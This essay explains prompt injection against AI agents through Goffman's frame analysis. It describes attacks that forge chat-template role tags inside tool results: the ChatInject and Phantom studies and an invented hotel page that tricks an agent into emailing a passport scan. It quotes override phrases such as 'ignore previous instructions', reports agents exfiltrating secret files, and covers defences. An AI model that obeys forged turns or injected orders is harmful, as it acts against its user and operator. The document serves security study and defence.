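# Prompt injection as exploitative fabrication of the frame an AI system believes it is in

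## Message roles and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that the model processes alongside its legitimate instructions, causing it to do something its operator or user never asked for. In a chat window, the result may be only a bad answer. The damage can be much greater with an agent, a language model with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) that a successful injection against an agent can set off a chain of real actions.

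### One stream of tokens

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Everything goes into the same sequence, including the operator's rules, the user's questions, the model's earlier replies and the contents of any web page it has opened. Early models had learned only to continue text and had no settled way of holding a conversation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?". Users got round this by writing their prompts like a script, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced these headings with formal role tags, which software inserts and users cannot control.

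A role is a label that shows where a piece of text came from, and role tags mark where that text begins and ends. A chat template is the set of rules for turning a list of messages into one tagged stream. OpenAI has published the template for its gpt-oss models, called harmony. In harmony, a special token opens each message and is followed by the name of the role. A second special token separates this header from the content, and a third closes the message. Each special token has its own number in the model's vocabulary (the opening marker is 200006), which distinguishes it from ordinary words. However, special tokens are in the same sequence as those words, and the model has no separate input that identifies who wrote what.

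Templates differ in the roles they use. Ye and colleagues use five: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Harmony has a separate developer role for what most people call the system prompt, and it puts the model's reasoning in its own channel under the assistant role. The five-role division is close enough to Harmony's for most purposes.

### A hotel page, step by step

The following session is invented but modeled on the weather example in OpenAI's guide to harmony. A travel company runs an agent with two tools, one that opens web pages and one that sends email from the user's account. A user planning a weekend away gives the agent the URL of a small hotel's web page and asks for a summary.

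Before the model receives anything, the surrounding software assembles an input. This software is an ordinary program that also runs the model's tools and records where each text came from. The input begins with the system text, in which the travel company describes the agent's task, the tone it should take and its two tools. The request follows in the user's own words, between tags that the software added. Finally, the software writes the opening of an assistant message, which the model continues.

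The model first reasons, in text the user does not normally see, that it must open the page to summarise it. It then writes a tool call, which gives the name of the browser tool and the hotel's web address in a fixed format and ends with a special token that signals a stop. The model cannot fetch the page itself, so the software reads the call, requests the page from the hotel's server and gets back a few paragraphs of text. They describe a hotel with twelve rooms, breakfast until ten, a car park behind the building and check-in from three o'clock.

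The software then sends the whole conversation again. This second input contains the system text, the request, the model's reasoning and its tool call, followed by a new message in the tool role with the hotel's paragraphs inside. It ends with another unfinished assistant message. Under OpenAI's guide, developers include the earlier reasoning so that the model can continue where it stopped. The model adds a little more reasoning and then the summary, which the software shows to the user. If the user then asks about parking, the guide recommends dropping the old reasoning and keeping the finished answer.

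By the second input, then, several parties have put words into a single stream.

| Role | Who wrote the words in the hotel session | What the role is for |
|---|---|---|
| System | The travel company | Sets the task, its limits and the tools |
| User | The person planning the trip | Makes the request |
| Reasoning | The model | Works out the next step |
| Assistant | The model | Calls tools and answers the user |
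| Tool | The hotel, or anyone able to edit its page | Supplies information |

Neither the travel company nor the user controls the text in the last row. If the page carries guest reviews, a stranger may have written part of it. The tool tag records how the text arrived but not who wrote it.

### The authority of each role

A message's role also determines its authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks fixed rules first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages, user messages, and default guidelines. Assistant messages, tool messages, quoted text, and attached files have no authority, so the model should treat any instruction in them as information. If the hotel's page includes an instruction to book by Friday, the agent may mention the deadline in its summary but should not make a booking.

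Users can give such text authority, however, so a simple ban on following it would not work. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file, and OpenAI wants the model to do so. The *Model Spec* also describes a user who tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. The user's permission is real, but an attacker has since added an instruction to the page to disable two-factor authentication. In this case, OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask.

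A model's reasoning formally has no more authority than a web page, because the model's own earlier messages rank at the bottom with tool output. Yet reasoning is useful only if later text builds on it, and Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning tag as marking text for the model to trust and act on. An attacker who could get text accepted as reasoning would therefore hardly need the authority of a higher-ranked role.

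A chat template doesn't enforce the ranking, so the model has to learn it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed training models to give system messages precedence over user messages, and user messages precedence over third-party content. They had observed that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers, and compared this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the scheme to five levels, credits Wallace and colleagues with the first training-based response to the problem.

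In their scheme, the model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. A car sales bot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but it should refuse if a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. To train the model on compatible instructions, the team split composite requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across the levels and taught the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. In one example, the system message tells the model to list the main verbs in the user's sentences, and the user writes that the model is now a greeting bot and must output only a greeting. The correct answer is a list of the verbs in the user's text.

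For web pages, they went further and assumed that every instruction in a search result was illegitimate. They trained a second model to write injections into search results, rewarding it for each success, and then trained the first model to answer as though the injections were absent.

The group applied these methods to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported better resistance on every evaluation. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) rose by over 30%, even though the group had deliberately left them out of the training data. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests. This seems hard to avoid entirely, because a model that never acted on lower-ranking text would resist injection but be of little use.

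Providers now train models to follow the role order. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), even training data not designed for this purpose encourages the same behaviour, because the replies in stored conversations nearly always comply with the system prompt. The paper concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement, because training gives text under a privileged tag more influence whether or not it deserves the tag.

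### Orders and imitations

Given these roles, prompt injection can be defined more strictly as an attack that gets a model to treat low-authority text as higher-authority instructions. The software developer Simon Willison wrote about it in 2022. Wallace and colleagues cite Perez and Ribeiro (2022) for the direct form, in which the user of an application types the injection, and Greshake and colleagues (2023) for the indirect form, in which it arrives inside third-party material. An injection on the hotel's page would be indirect, and the user who asked for the summary would be its victim.

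Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In one test, Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a command line and a local file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page. The page concealed a fake user command to send the file away. They ran 100 attacks and counted each upload of the file to a remote server as a success. Most of the models uploaded the file in 0 to 2% of attacks, but the small open model gpt-oss-20b uploaded it in 26%.

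Such rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes agents that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH hardened with a method called PIPETTE. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, off-the-shelf injections succeeded against these agents in less than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of forty tasks. The team chose those forty because simple attacks had worked on them against an unprotected model, so the higher figure is a stress test, and a buyer would learn little from either figure alone.

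Some injections merely give an order. Wallace and colleagues open with an email that proposes a meeting at ten, followed by an order in capitals to ignore previous instructions and forward the entire inbox. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a web page with a message telling visiting language models to include a particular link. Neither text hides where it comes from. A model that recognizes such text as tool output and has learned the instruction hierarchy can disregard it.

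Other injections imitate a trusted source. Suppose an attacker edits the hotel's page so that the description breaks off after the check-in time, followed by what looks like a new message from the user. The message thanks the assistant for the summary and asks it to email a passport scan to the front desk, at an address the attacker controls. A model that mistook this for the user's request could send the scan while still respecting the hierarchy. Attackers can also imitate a system message, a developer's note or the model's own reasoning. These imitations can be compared to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called a fabrication, an intentional arrangement of activity that gives someone a false belief about what is going on.

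Plain commands and imitations can overlap. If Ye and colleagues are right that models judge the source of a text largely by its style, a blunt command on a web page may also succeed because it sounds like a user. The two still call for different remedies. Training a model more firmly in whom to obey should help against a plain command, but it will not stop an imitation unless the model can also tell where the text came from.

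### How far the problem is from solved

SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fixed this by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, because a language model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. The post advises organisations to work on reducing the impact instead, as Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reported that December. The same month, OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the problem is "unlikely to ever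 be fully 'solved'".

More training on known attacks does not reliably make a model better at resisting new ones. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH team retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful injections from one attack tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. The copy trained on more examples did worse against attacks new to both. At its weakest, it was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy. The sample is small, though Help Net Security notes the same pattern in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to attack tools that reword a few tricks over and over.

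OpenAI's later measurements are far better than its 2025 remark might suggest. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company's safety report of 7 October on those two models, has a section on prompt injection. A Chinese news article on the report, Bao Yilong's (鲍奕龙) *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives GPT-6 Sol's scores as 99.99% for keeping to the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% for withstanding indirect injection. The tests used GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack method, which the company also uses in training. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about 29 in 1,000 succeeded.

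## Goffman on frames, fabrications and their collapse

Erving Goffman (1922–82) was a Canadian-American sociologist who studied how people behave in one another's presence. *Frame Analysis* (1974) is his general account of how people work out what kind of situation they are in, and how others can mislead them about it. He wrote about people, mostly in face-to-face interaction, and nobody seems to have applied his scheme to prompt injection yet.

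Goffman started from the philosopher William James, who asked under what circumstances we think things are real, rather than what reality is. Goffman turned this into a question that anyone entering a situation has to answer: "What is it that's going on here?" (p. 8). People usually answer it without noticing.

### Frames and keyings

A frame is a participant's understanding of what is going on, which they use to interpret a stretch of activity. Goffman defines frames more abstractly, on pages 10 and 11, as the principles of organisation that govern events, at least social ones, and our involvement in them. In a 1975 review of the book in *Contemporary Sociology*, Murray Davis gives the example of a death that the police attribute to a heart attack and a detective attributes to murder. The police see the death as a natural event, which nobody guided, while the detective sees it as a social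 event, which somebody guided. Goffman treated natural and social frames as the two basic kinds.

People seldom invent their frames, as A. D. Kovalev points out in the preface to his Russian translation of one chapter, published as *Укоренение деятельности в окружающем мире* (Гофман, 2002). Sociologists before Goffman used the phrase "definition of the situation", which many readers took to mean that a situation is whatever people define it to be. Goffman thought that society creates most definitions, and that individuals only estimate which one applies and act on that estimate. A deceiver can therefore choose from many ready-made frames in which the victim already knows how to behave.

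In a keying, everyone involved knows that the frame has changed. Goffman describes it on pages 43 and 44 as a set of conventions that turn an already meaningful activity into one that is patterned on it but that the participants see as quite different. Two brothers wrestling on a carpet use the holds and grimaces of a fight, but both know they aren't fighting. Rehearsals, ceremonies, films and puppet shows are also keyings. The word comes from music, where the same tune can be played in another key.

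### Fabrications

A fabrication also changes the frame, but not everyone involved knows it. Goffman defined it (p. 83) as an intentional effort by one or more people to manage activity so that one or more others form a false belief about what is going on. Those others are "contained" in the fabrication for as long as they remain unaware of it.

Each part of the definition excludes some cases. A passer-by who mistakes a film shoot for a bank robbery has a false belief, but nobody intended to cause it. A car dealer who lies about the mileage does intend to mislead, but the buyer is right that a sale is going on, so on a strict reading the dealer has told a lie inside a genuine frame. This distinction is hard to apply to larger lies, because someone who pays for a car that does not exist isn't taking part in a sale at all. The definition also requires a belief, which makes its use for language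 models debatable.

Some fabrications are benign. Friends who hide in a dark room before a surprise birthday party deceive the guest of honour until the lights go on, and no one is worse off. Davis lists leg-pulls, practical jokes and psychology experiments as other examples. A test environment that leads an AI system to treat a simulated task as real is presumably benign too.

Goffman discussed the other kind of fabrication, which he spelled "exploitive", on page 103. Burgard and Schlembach (2013), in *Frames of Fraud*, quote him as saying that one party contains others in a construction "clearly inimical to their private interests". He added that private interests means what the community would take them to be, so a swindler can't excuse himself by saying that his victim enjoyed the attention or agreed to every step.

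Davis's examples of exploitative fabrications are espionage, con games and frame-ups. The frame-up fits Goffman's wording less well than the con game does, because it deceives the police or the court but harms an innocent suspect. The forged message on the hotel's web page would work like a frame-up, misleading the agent at the user's expense.

### Why a fabrication can collapse

A fabrication ends in discreditation when someone contained in it learns that it was made up. Keyings can't end this way. If the brothers' father looks in and says they are only playing, he tells them nothing new and they carry on. If someone tells the birthday guest on the doorstep that her friends are waiting inside in the dark, the surprise is over, although nothing in the living room has changed.

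Davis traces the difference between a keying and a fabrication to unequal knowledge. In a keying, all the participants share the relevant knowledge, while a fabrication needs some of them not to know what the others know. The fabricators have to keep those people from finding out, and a slip, a tip-off or a telltale object may be enough to inform them. The fabrication can continue even when many other people know about it. Half the street may know about a surprise party, but the guest of honour remains contained until somebody tells her.

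Keyings do fail, but for other reasons. Davis mentions error, open dispute and ambiguity, where someone can't tell which frame applies. When a play fight turns into a real one, the keying stops, but the minutes before it were still play. Discreditation changes the meaning of what has already happened. The victim of a swindle has to reinterpret the friendly phone calls and helpful advice, and he also learns something about the people behind them.

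Davis concludes that fabrications are more likely to break down than keyings and more discrediting to those who sustain them. The claim about discredit follows from the argument about knowledge. The claim about breakdown is less certain, because he offers no count and any count would miss the fabrications that nobody discovers.

People whose frame has collapsed may be disoriented for a while. Some lose interest, like the audience at a bad play, and others become absorbed in whoever or whatever destroyed the frame. Goffman called this absorption "negative experience" because it takes its character from what it is not (p. 379).

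### What leaves a frame open to abuse

Goffman first describes the conventions that society supplies for framing and then, according to Helle in *Erving Goffman Symbolic Interactionist*, examines how people can abuse and endanger them. Frame vulnerability therefore depends more on features of the situation that can lead anyone to misread it or be deceived about it than on how gullible a particular person is.

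One such feature is the way an activity fits into its surroundings. "The Anchoring of Activity", the chapter from page 247 that Kovalev translated, opens with two men at a table deciding between chess and draughts. The games are quite different to them, but a stranger, an employer or a policeman who wants a word with them need only know that they are playing a board game, because both games need much the same light and have much the same etiquette for interruptions. Goffman adds that a jug may hold anything, while its handle fits it into one limited part of the world. People on the outside deal with an activity under a broad heading, so a deceiver who gets the heading right has some freedom about what he puts under it, though Goffman doesn't draw this conclusion here.

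Brackets mark where an activity starts and stops, in time and in space. In theatre, the curtain and the edge of the stage are particularly clear brackets. The audience relies on them to follow the play but doesn't count them as part of it. Goffman's example of brackets failing is televised wrestling, in which the villain may attack the umpire himself, "as though a sentence were to disregard its own punctuation marks" (p. 417). The wrestlers break the rules in full view, for entertainment. Deceivers can instead covertly put a bracket where none belongs. A journalist fakes a closing bracket when she closes her notebook to suggest that the interview is over but goes on listening.

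People also need to know who is speaking. In "Out-of-Frame Activity", from page 201, Goffman separates the main line of an activity from several subordinate tracks. One of them, the directional track, consists of signs that regulate the activity without belonging to its content. These include what he called connectives, which tie words or acts to the person responsible for them. A listener in the room can see whose lips are moving, a novelist writes "he said", and a letter ends with a signature. Readers take in such signs almost without noticing, which makes them efficient but also easy to exploit. Anyone who can write a letter can try to write the signature too, since both are just ink on the page. Role tags in a chat template also identify the speaker, but ordinary users can't type the special tokens.

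The anchoring chapter also discusses the history that people and objects carry with them. A painting hung somewhere before it reached the auction, a guest at a party came from somewhere, and in principle somebody could find out where. A deceiver therefore has to supply a false history or hope that nobody looks for the true one.

Goffman distinguished two states of mind that can lead a person to look more closely. Someone in doubt can't tell which frame applies, like a passer-by who wonders whether he is watching a robbery or the filming of one. Someone with a suspicion believes, rightly or wrongly, that others have arranged the activity to deceive him. The two states differ, so they seem to call for different behaviour. The passer-by can settle his doubt by walking closer and noticing the cameras. A customer who suspects a swindle gains little by studying the documents the swindler gave him,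 and does better to ask someone the swindler can't influence. A person who acts on a mistaken suspicion, however, may ruin an honest transaction.

Fabrications can also sit inside one another, as Goffman discussed in "Structural Issues in Fabrications", from page 156. A play about swindlers puts a keying around a fabrication. A detective who has learned of a swindle and poses as a trusting customer puts a second fabrication around the first, so that the swindler now has the false belief. Their conversation may sound exactly as it did before the detective knew. Uncovering one layer therefore doesn't prove to the person inside that no others remain. A swindler who admits that the investment was bogus and offers to help recover the money, for a fee, may have moved his victim from one fabrication into another.

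Goffman's chapter "The Vulnerabilities of Experience" (from page 439) includes the frame trap, the hardest position to escape from. On page 440 he describes deception as work done to ensure that people start out with incorrect assumptions. When later evidence reaches them, they already have a way of interpreting it. In a frame trap, new evidence and even attempts to check confirm the false interpretation. Suppose a hospital admits a sane man by mistake as delusional. The staff record his insistence that he is well as a symptom, and if he becomes angry they record that too. The staff need not wish him ill, since a frame trap can arise without a deceiver.

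### Thirty victims of internet fraud

Burgard and Schlembach, researchers at the Austrian Road Safety Board, applied the scheme to interviews with 30 people in Austria who had fallen for internet fraud. They interviewed 16 women and 14 men, and those who gave their age were between 29 and 73. Some had been defrauded more than once, so the interviews covered 32 offences. In twelve of these, the victims had paid for goods that never came, or that were wrong or damaged. Seven involved downloads with a hidden fee. The rest included cases of sellers not being paid, dubious job offers, lotteries and inheritances. Eleven respondents said the fraud had taken place on eBay.

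The authors regard all fraud as exploitative fabrication and divide the victim's path through it into three stages. They modelled these stages on the anthropologist Arnold van Gennep's analysis of rites of passage, the ceremonies by which a person leaves one social position and enters another.

They call the first stage "getting hooked on". The fraudster has to strengthen a wish or fear the victim already has while lowering the victim's caution. They compare this to angling, because the fraudster puts out bait and the victim comes to it. Much of the deception depends on appearances. A man selling a car to a supposed buyer in London received counterfeit emails with eBay and PayPal logos and thought the arrangement looked very secure, but the money never came.

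In the second stage, "staying attuned", the fraudster has to keep doubts from growing. Victims often helped him do this. When goods failed to arrive, they supposed they had phoned at a bad moment or the seller was on holiday, and they accepted that he needed a little more time. Each explanation was reasonable by itself, since honest sellers do go on holiday, and each left the frame of an ordinary sale intact.

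One man's purchase of a mobile phone shows how far this can go. He badly wanted a model that cost 500 euros in a shop, and a private seller who said he lived in western Austria offered it for 300. The buyer chose to pay on delivery so that he could inspect the phone first, but when the parcel came he paid the postman before opening it. The parcel had come from eastern Austria and contained a used rear light from a car. He rang the post office, which could do nothing, and then tried the seller without success. Even then he told himself that everyone makes mistakes and decided to give the seller some time.

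By then he was holding about the strongest contrary evidence a buyer could have. In Goffman's terms, he was in doubt about the contents of the parcel but did not yet suspect the seller, so he took the rear light for an error within a genuine sale. A fact that contradicts a fabrication can therefore discredit it only when the contained person stops finding other explanations for the fact.

Another victim did check, and checking strengthened his false belief. An email from a foreign lawyer informed him that his brother in Spain had died and that he was the beneficiary of an insurance policy. He did have a brother abroad, with whom he had lost contact. The authors suggest that such messages work like horoscopes, because a few of the many recipients will find that the story fits their lives. This man looked the lawyer up on Google and everything seemed in order, so he sent more than 1,000 euros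 and never heard from him again. His search could show at most that a lawyer of that name existed, but he took it as support for the whole story, which comes close to a frame trap.

A fraud could also rely on fear instead of hope. A man who had downloaded some software received a lawyer's letter demanding payment by a deadline. He phoned and faxed but reached no one until the day before the deadline, when an unfriendly woman answered. He paid because he couldn't afford a lawsuit. Afterwards he asked the Chamber of Labour, which represents employees in Austria, and learned that it knew the company well for taking money and giving nothing in return.

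The name of the third stage, "cooling out", comes from Goffman's 1952 article about confidence tricksters, who leave someone with the victim to reconcile him to his loss. The Austrian victims mostly had to do this for themselves. They called their own behaviour stupid, resolved to be more careful, warned friends or gathered information about the fraudster. Only six of the 30 went to the police. The man with the brother in Spain was too ashamed to tell anyone. A woman who had paid for e-books as part of a bogus job tried to pass on her loss by selling them to others.

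The study is limited evidence for Goffman's scheme. The authors came to the interviews with the three stages already in mind and sorted the material by type of fraud, assuming that the same process was at work in every case. They interviewed only people who had been taken in. Without a comparison group who received the same email and deleted it, they can't say which features of a fraud determine whether it succeeds. Some of the downloads are also doubtful cases of fabrication. One victim faced five pages of terms and conditions that, in his words, no one reads. If the price was somewhere in those pages, the company was relying on his inattention more than on any false statement. The interviews do provide detail about how people inside a false frame handle facts that don't fit, and the accounts agree with one another on that point.

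### Whether every check also serves the deceiver

Sociologists have read Goffman in two ways, as a theorist of the trust and courtesy that keep everyday life running and as a theorist of deceit. Manning (2000), in *Credibility, Agency, and the Interaction Order*, argues that both readings describe one subject, which he calls the production of credibility. An honest person and a confidence trickster both need others to believe them, and they use the same means. Manning's main support is Goffman's remark in *Frame Analysis* (p. 445) that whatever we use to check claims provides "a detailed recipe for those inclined to cook up reality".

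Goffman had held some version of this view for over twenty years. In a 1951 article on symbols of social class, such as accent and dress, he listed six devices that keep people from claiming a status they don't have, and pointed out that impostors can use them too. The view also underlies his method, since studying fakes would teach us little about ordinary life if forgers and honest people worked with different materials. On page 251, in a passage quoted in *Frame Analysis kognitiva interaktiva och situationella aspekter i Goffmans ramanalys*, he wrote that we can learn how our sense of ordinary reality arises by studying "how reality is mimicked and/or how it is faked".

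His essay "Expression Games", in *Strategic Interaction* (1969), breaks the contest between deceiver and observer into five moves. Manning regards it as Goffman's basic theory of deception. In a customs hall, for example, a traveller who sweats because the hall is hot, without thinking about who may be watching, makes an unwitting move. An officer who takes the traveller as he appears makes a naive move. A smuggler who strolls up and chats about the weather because he knows officers look for nerves makes a covering move. An officer who tests him with an unexpected question about his hotel makes an uncovering move. If the smuggler has prepared for such questions and answers with a natural-looking hesitation, he makes a counter-uncovering move, and his answer gives the officer a reason to let him through.

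William Gamson, whose review of *Frame Analysis* appeared beside Davis's, makes the point about checks more carefully. He writes on page 604 that some evidence is hard to fake and therefore especially useful for finding out what is going on. That usefulness gives deceivers their strongest reason to fake it, but doesn't give them the means. Goffman's remark about a recipe is convincing if it means that deceivers can learn what to imitate from every check people are known to rely on. The claim that they can always produce the imitation is much bolder, and neither Goffman's remark nor Gamson's commits its author to it.

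The Austrian cases support this, though they are only a handful of stories. The car seller's check was easy to defeat, because anyone can copy the PayPal logo into an email. The heir's search was only slightly better, because a fraudster can use the name of a real lawyer. The phone buyer was entitled to open the parcel before paying, and the fraud would have failed if he had, because the seller had no phone to put in it. The Chamber of Labour would also have warned the man with the download if he had asked before paying, and the company could do little about what the Chamber knew. The value of a check thus seems to depend on how hard its result is to fake and on whether the deceiver controls the place where the victim looks.

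The phone buyer's story still gives the darker reading some support. Payment on delivery reassured him because it gave him the chance to inspect the goods, but he did not inspect them. The safeguard helped the seller even though the seller had forged nothing.

### Objections to the method

Gamson asked whether Goffman's way of doing sociology can produce testable propositions, whether a master can teach the technique to a novice, and whether it has methods that match its theory of knowledge (p. 603). He thought all three questions could be answered, though nobody had yet answered some of them well, and he described them as unfinished business rather than fundamental flaws.

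*Debates in Frame Analysis*, a later online guide to the field, is harsher. It quotes Gamson's phrase "sociological art form" and takes him to mean that the approach is too ill-defined to teach to graduate students, which is a stronger claim than he made. It adds that researchers now cite Goffman mainly for symbolic reasons, because current frame analysis has little in common with his. Persson (2019), in *Framing Social Interaction*, describes the same difficulty more sympathetically. He has worked with Goffman's texts for about twenty-five years and admits that *Frame Analysis* was long a mystery to him. He made sense of it only when he began to treat it as a practical method for studying the many realities of social interaction.

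Davis complains more specifically that, in his concrete applications, Goffman is sometimes unclear about whether frames organise a person's experience of events or the events themselves. Goffman partly answers this at the start of the anchoring chapter, where he says that the premises he calls a frame exist both in the mind and in the activity. That may be enough for honest activity, where the two normally match. But throughout Goffman's account of fabrication, the victim holds a false belief about the activity, which the fabricator has deliberately produced. An analyst of a fabrication therefore has to specify whether "the frame" means what the victim believes or what the fabricator is doing.

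Manning also finds that Goffman mostly modeled how interaction is built and said much less about the people who take part in it or what motivates them. Burgard and Schlembach had to fill that gap with their own account of wants and fears.

Their paper also shows how easily keying and fabrication can be confused. They first use a theatre play to illustrate keying, and a paragraph later they class theatre, together with magic tricks, as a harmless type of fabrication. Davis classes plays as keyings, which fits Goffman's definitions better because the audience at *King Lear* knows that it is watching actors. A magic show is less clear, since the audience knows that there is a trick but not what it is. Asking who knew what, and when, usually settles such cases, and two analysts with the same facts have a fair chance of reaching the same answer.

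## Forged conversation turns inside tool results

Some attackers copy the role tags that mark who is speaking in a conversation. They put these tags in a web page or an email so that the text seems to break off and a new message from the user or the system seems to start, although all of it belongs to a single tool result.

### A false ending on the hotel's page

To make the forged request for a passport scan look like a message from the user, the attacker places two things before it on the hotel's page: a copy of the mark that closes a tool message, and a short assistant message, in the usual tags, that gives a plausible summary of the hotel. The request and its word of thanks follow inside copied user tags.

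The surrounding software puts the whole page into one tool message, as it did with the version without forged turns, then adds the real closing mark and opens an assistant message for the model to continue. But the stream now reads like a longer conversation in which the assistant has already delivered the summary and the user has asked for something else. A model that continues that conversation will write a call to the email tool. The software's own record of the session is still correct, and a detector could use it.

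### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged tags add to an ordinary injection. They prepared four versions of each attack. The first, in plain text, told the model to ignore all previous instructions and then gave the attacker's task. The second used the same words but put the opening command inside forged system tags and the task inside forged user tags. The third was a seven-turn conversation, written by GPT-4.1 and inserted with plain speaker labels, that presented the attacker's task as an extra request authorised by the user. The fourth put forged tags around every turn of that conversation.

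Gradual persuasion works well in jailbreaks, but someone who plants text on a web page has only one chance and can't respond to the model's output. A forged dialogue gets around this because the attacker writes both sides. In one example, the forged user asks what a transaction requires, the forged assistant replies that a compatibility check needs the phone model, and the user tells the assistant to include it.

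The team used two public benchmarks. InjecAgent gives an agent one poisoned tool result and checks whether it calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs complete tasks, in this case from Slack, travel booking and banking, and counts an attack only if the agent carries out all of the attacker's steps. These are the average success rates over six open-weight models, whose developers publish both the models and their templates:

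| Version of the attack | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Same words in forged tags | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Dialogue with plain labels | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Dialogue in forged tags | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the tags differ. But models varied widely around the averages. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain order but followed the tagged one in 57.3% of cases, while Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Grok-2's template has little more than a light separator between turns, and the team suggests that clearer tags make a forgery more authoritative.

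The value of the dialogue is harder to judge because, among attacks with forged tags, it raised the success rate for four of the six models on each benchmark and lowered it for the other two. Adding more turns made little difference. Dialogues that used time pressure or the threat of social punishment generally did better than those that used negotiation.

A user might sometimes notice that something had gone wrong, because an agent that follows the forged request often drops the real one. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-235B completed 80.7% of users' tasks without an attack, 50.9% when the injected order had no forged tags, and 28.3% when it did.

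The team also tried each model's tags on the others. On InjecAgent, the wrong tags were often worse for the attacker than no tags. Llama-4 followed the plain instruction in 50.1% of cases, but only 22.2% when it came in Qwen's tags. On AgentDojo, another model's tags often beat the plain instruction. They worked better the more their internal representations resembled those of the target's own tags. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on can stack several sets of tags around one instruction, and stacked tags beat the plain instruction on all three models the team tried.

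Results were mixed on three closed models, whose templates are secret. Tags from OpenAI's open gpt-oss model raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%. Against Gemini-2.5-Pro, five of the seven sets of tags did worse than the order without tags. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models have templates like those of their open relatives. The models may also respond to almost anything that looks like a tag, which would explain some of the same results.

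Finally, the team tested five defences on Qwen3-235B and Grok-3. Three change the prompt by warning the model about injections, putting delimiters around tool output, or repeating the user's request after it. Even with these defences, forged tags succeeded more often than the plain order did against an undefended model. The other two, ProtectAI's classifier and Lakera Guard, scan tool output for injections, and they reduced the success of every version. They caught the tagged dialogue more often than the untagged one, so the tags seem to have made the forgery easier to detect. But such a detector discards the entire tool result, so the person planning a weekend away would get no summary of the hotel.

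### Structural template injection

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Phantom, a system that forges the same sequence as in the hotel example: the end of the tool result, a reply from the assistant and a new request from the user. Phantom searches for tags that work on models whose templates are secret. It starts from 78 public templates, which language models and simple rewriting rules expand into more than 20,000 variants. A small model then converts each variant into a list of numbers, with similar templates getting similar numbers, and a search algorithm uses these lists to look for the most effective templates.

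Testing every candidate with a real attack would be slow and risky, so the team devised a harmless substitute. They tell a model to number its replies, and it begins with round one. They then give it a document containing a forged assistant reply for round two. A model that treats the forgery as part of the document will number its next reply two. If it writes three, it has counted the forged reply as its own.

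On AgentDojo, Phantom's attacks succeeded in 79.76% of cases on average, compared with 54.09% for unmodified public templates and 39.86% for an injection in ordinary language. The targets were mostly closed models such as GPT-4.1. Like the models in the ChatInject study, they date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the newest systems.

The team also tried a filter that strips tag-like text from tool results. On AgentDojo's office tasks, it cut Phantom's success rate from 67.53% to 41.56% against Qwen3-Max, but only from 75.97% to 74.03% against GPT-4.1. The search had found variants that the filter didn't detect.

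The attack also worked outside the benchmark. Deng and colleagues tested 942 commercial agents at a large technology company and found 70 vulnerabilities. In a separate case, they put forged turns in the comments under public web pages. When Agentbay, an agent on Alibaba's cloud, tried to summarise one of these pages, the forged turns gave the attacker full control of the agent's cloud desktop. The provider confirmed the flaw.

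### The bracket and the past

Role tags in a conversation with a model are both brackets and connectives in Goffman's sense, because they mark where each message starts and ends and identify its speaker. A forged turn abuses both functions. It makes the tool's message appear to end early, then attributes the text that follows to the user. This is similar to the journalist who closes her notebook and keeps listening, since in both cases the activity continues after it seems to have ended.

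The attacker also forges earlier turns in the conversation. A request for a passport scan would look odd in the middle of a hotel description, but it is something a traveller might well ask for after receiving a summary and saying thanks. The forged reply also makes the user's real task look finished, so the model has no reason to return to it. The attacker thus supplies in advance the kind of innocent explanation that many of the Austrian fraud victims came up with themselves.

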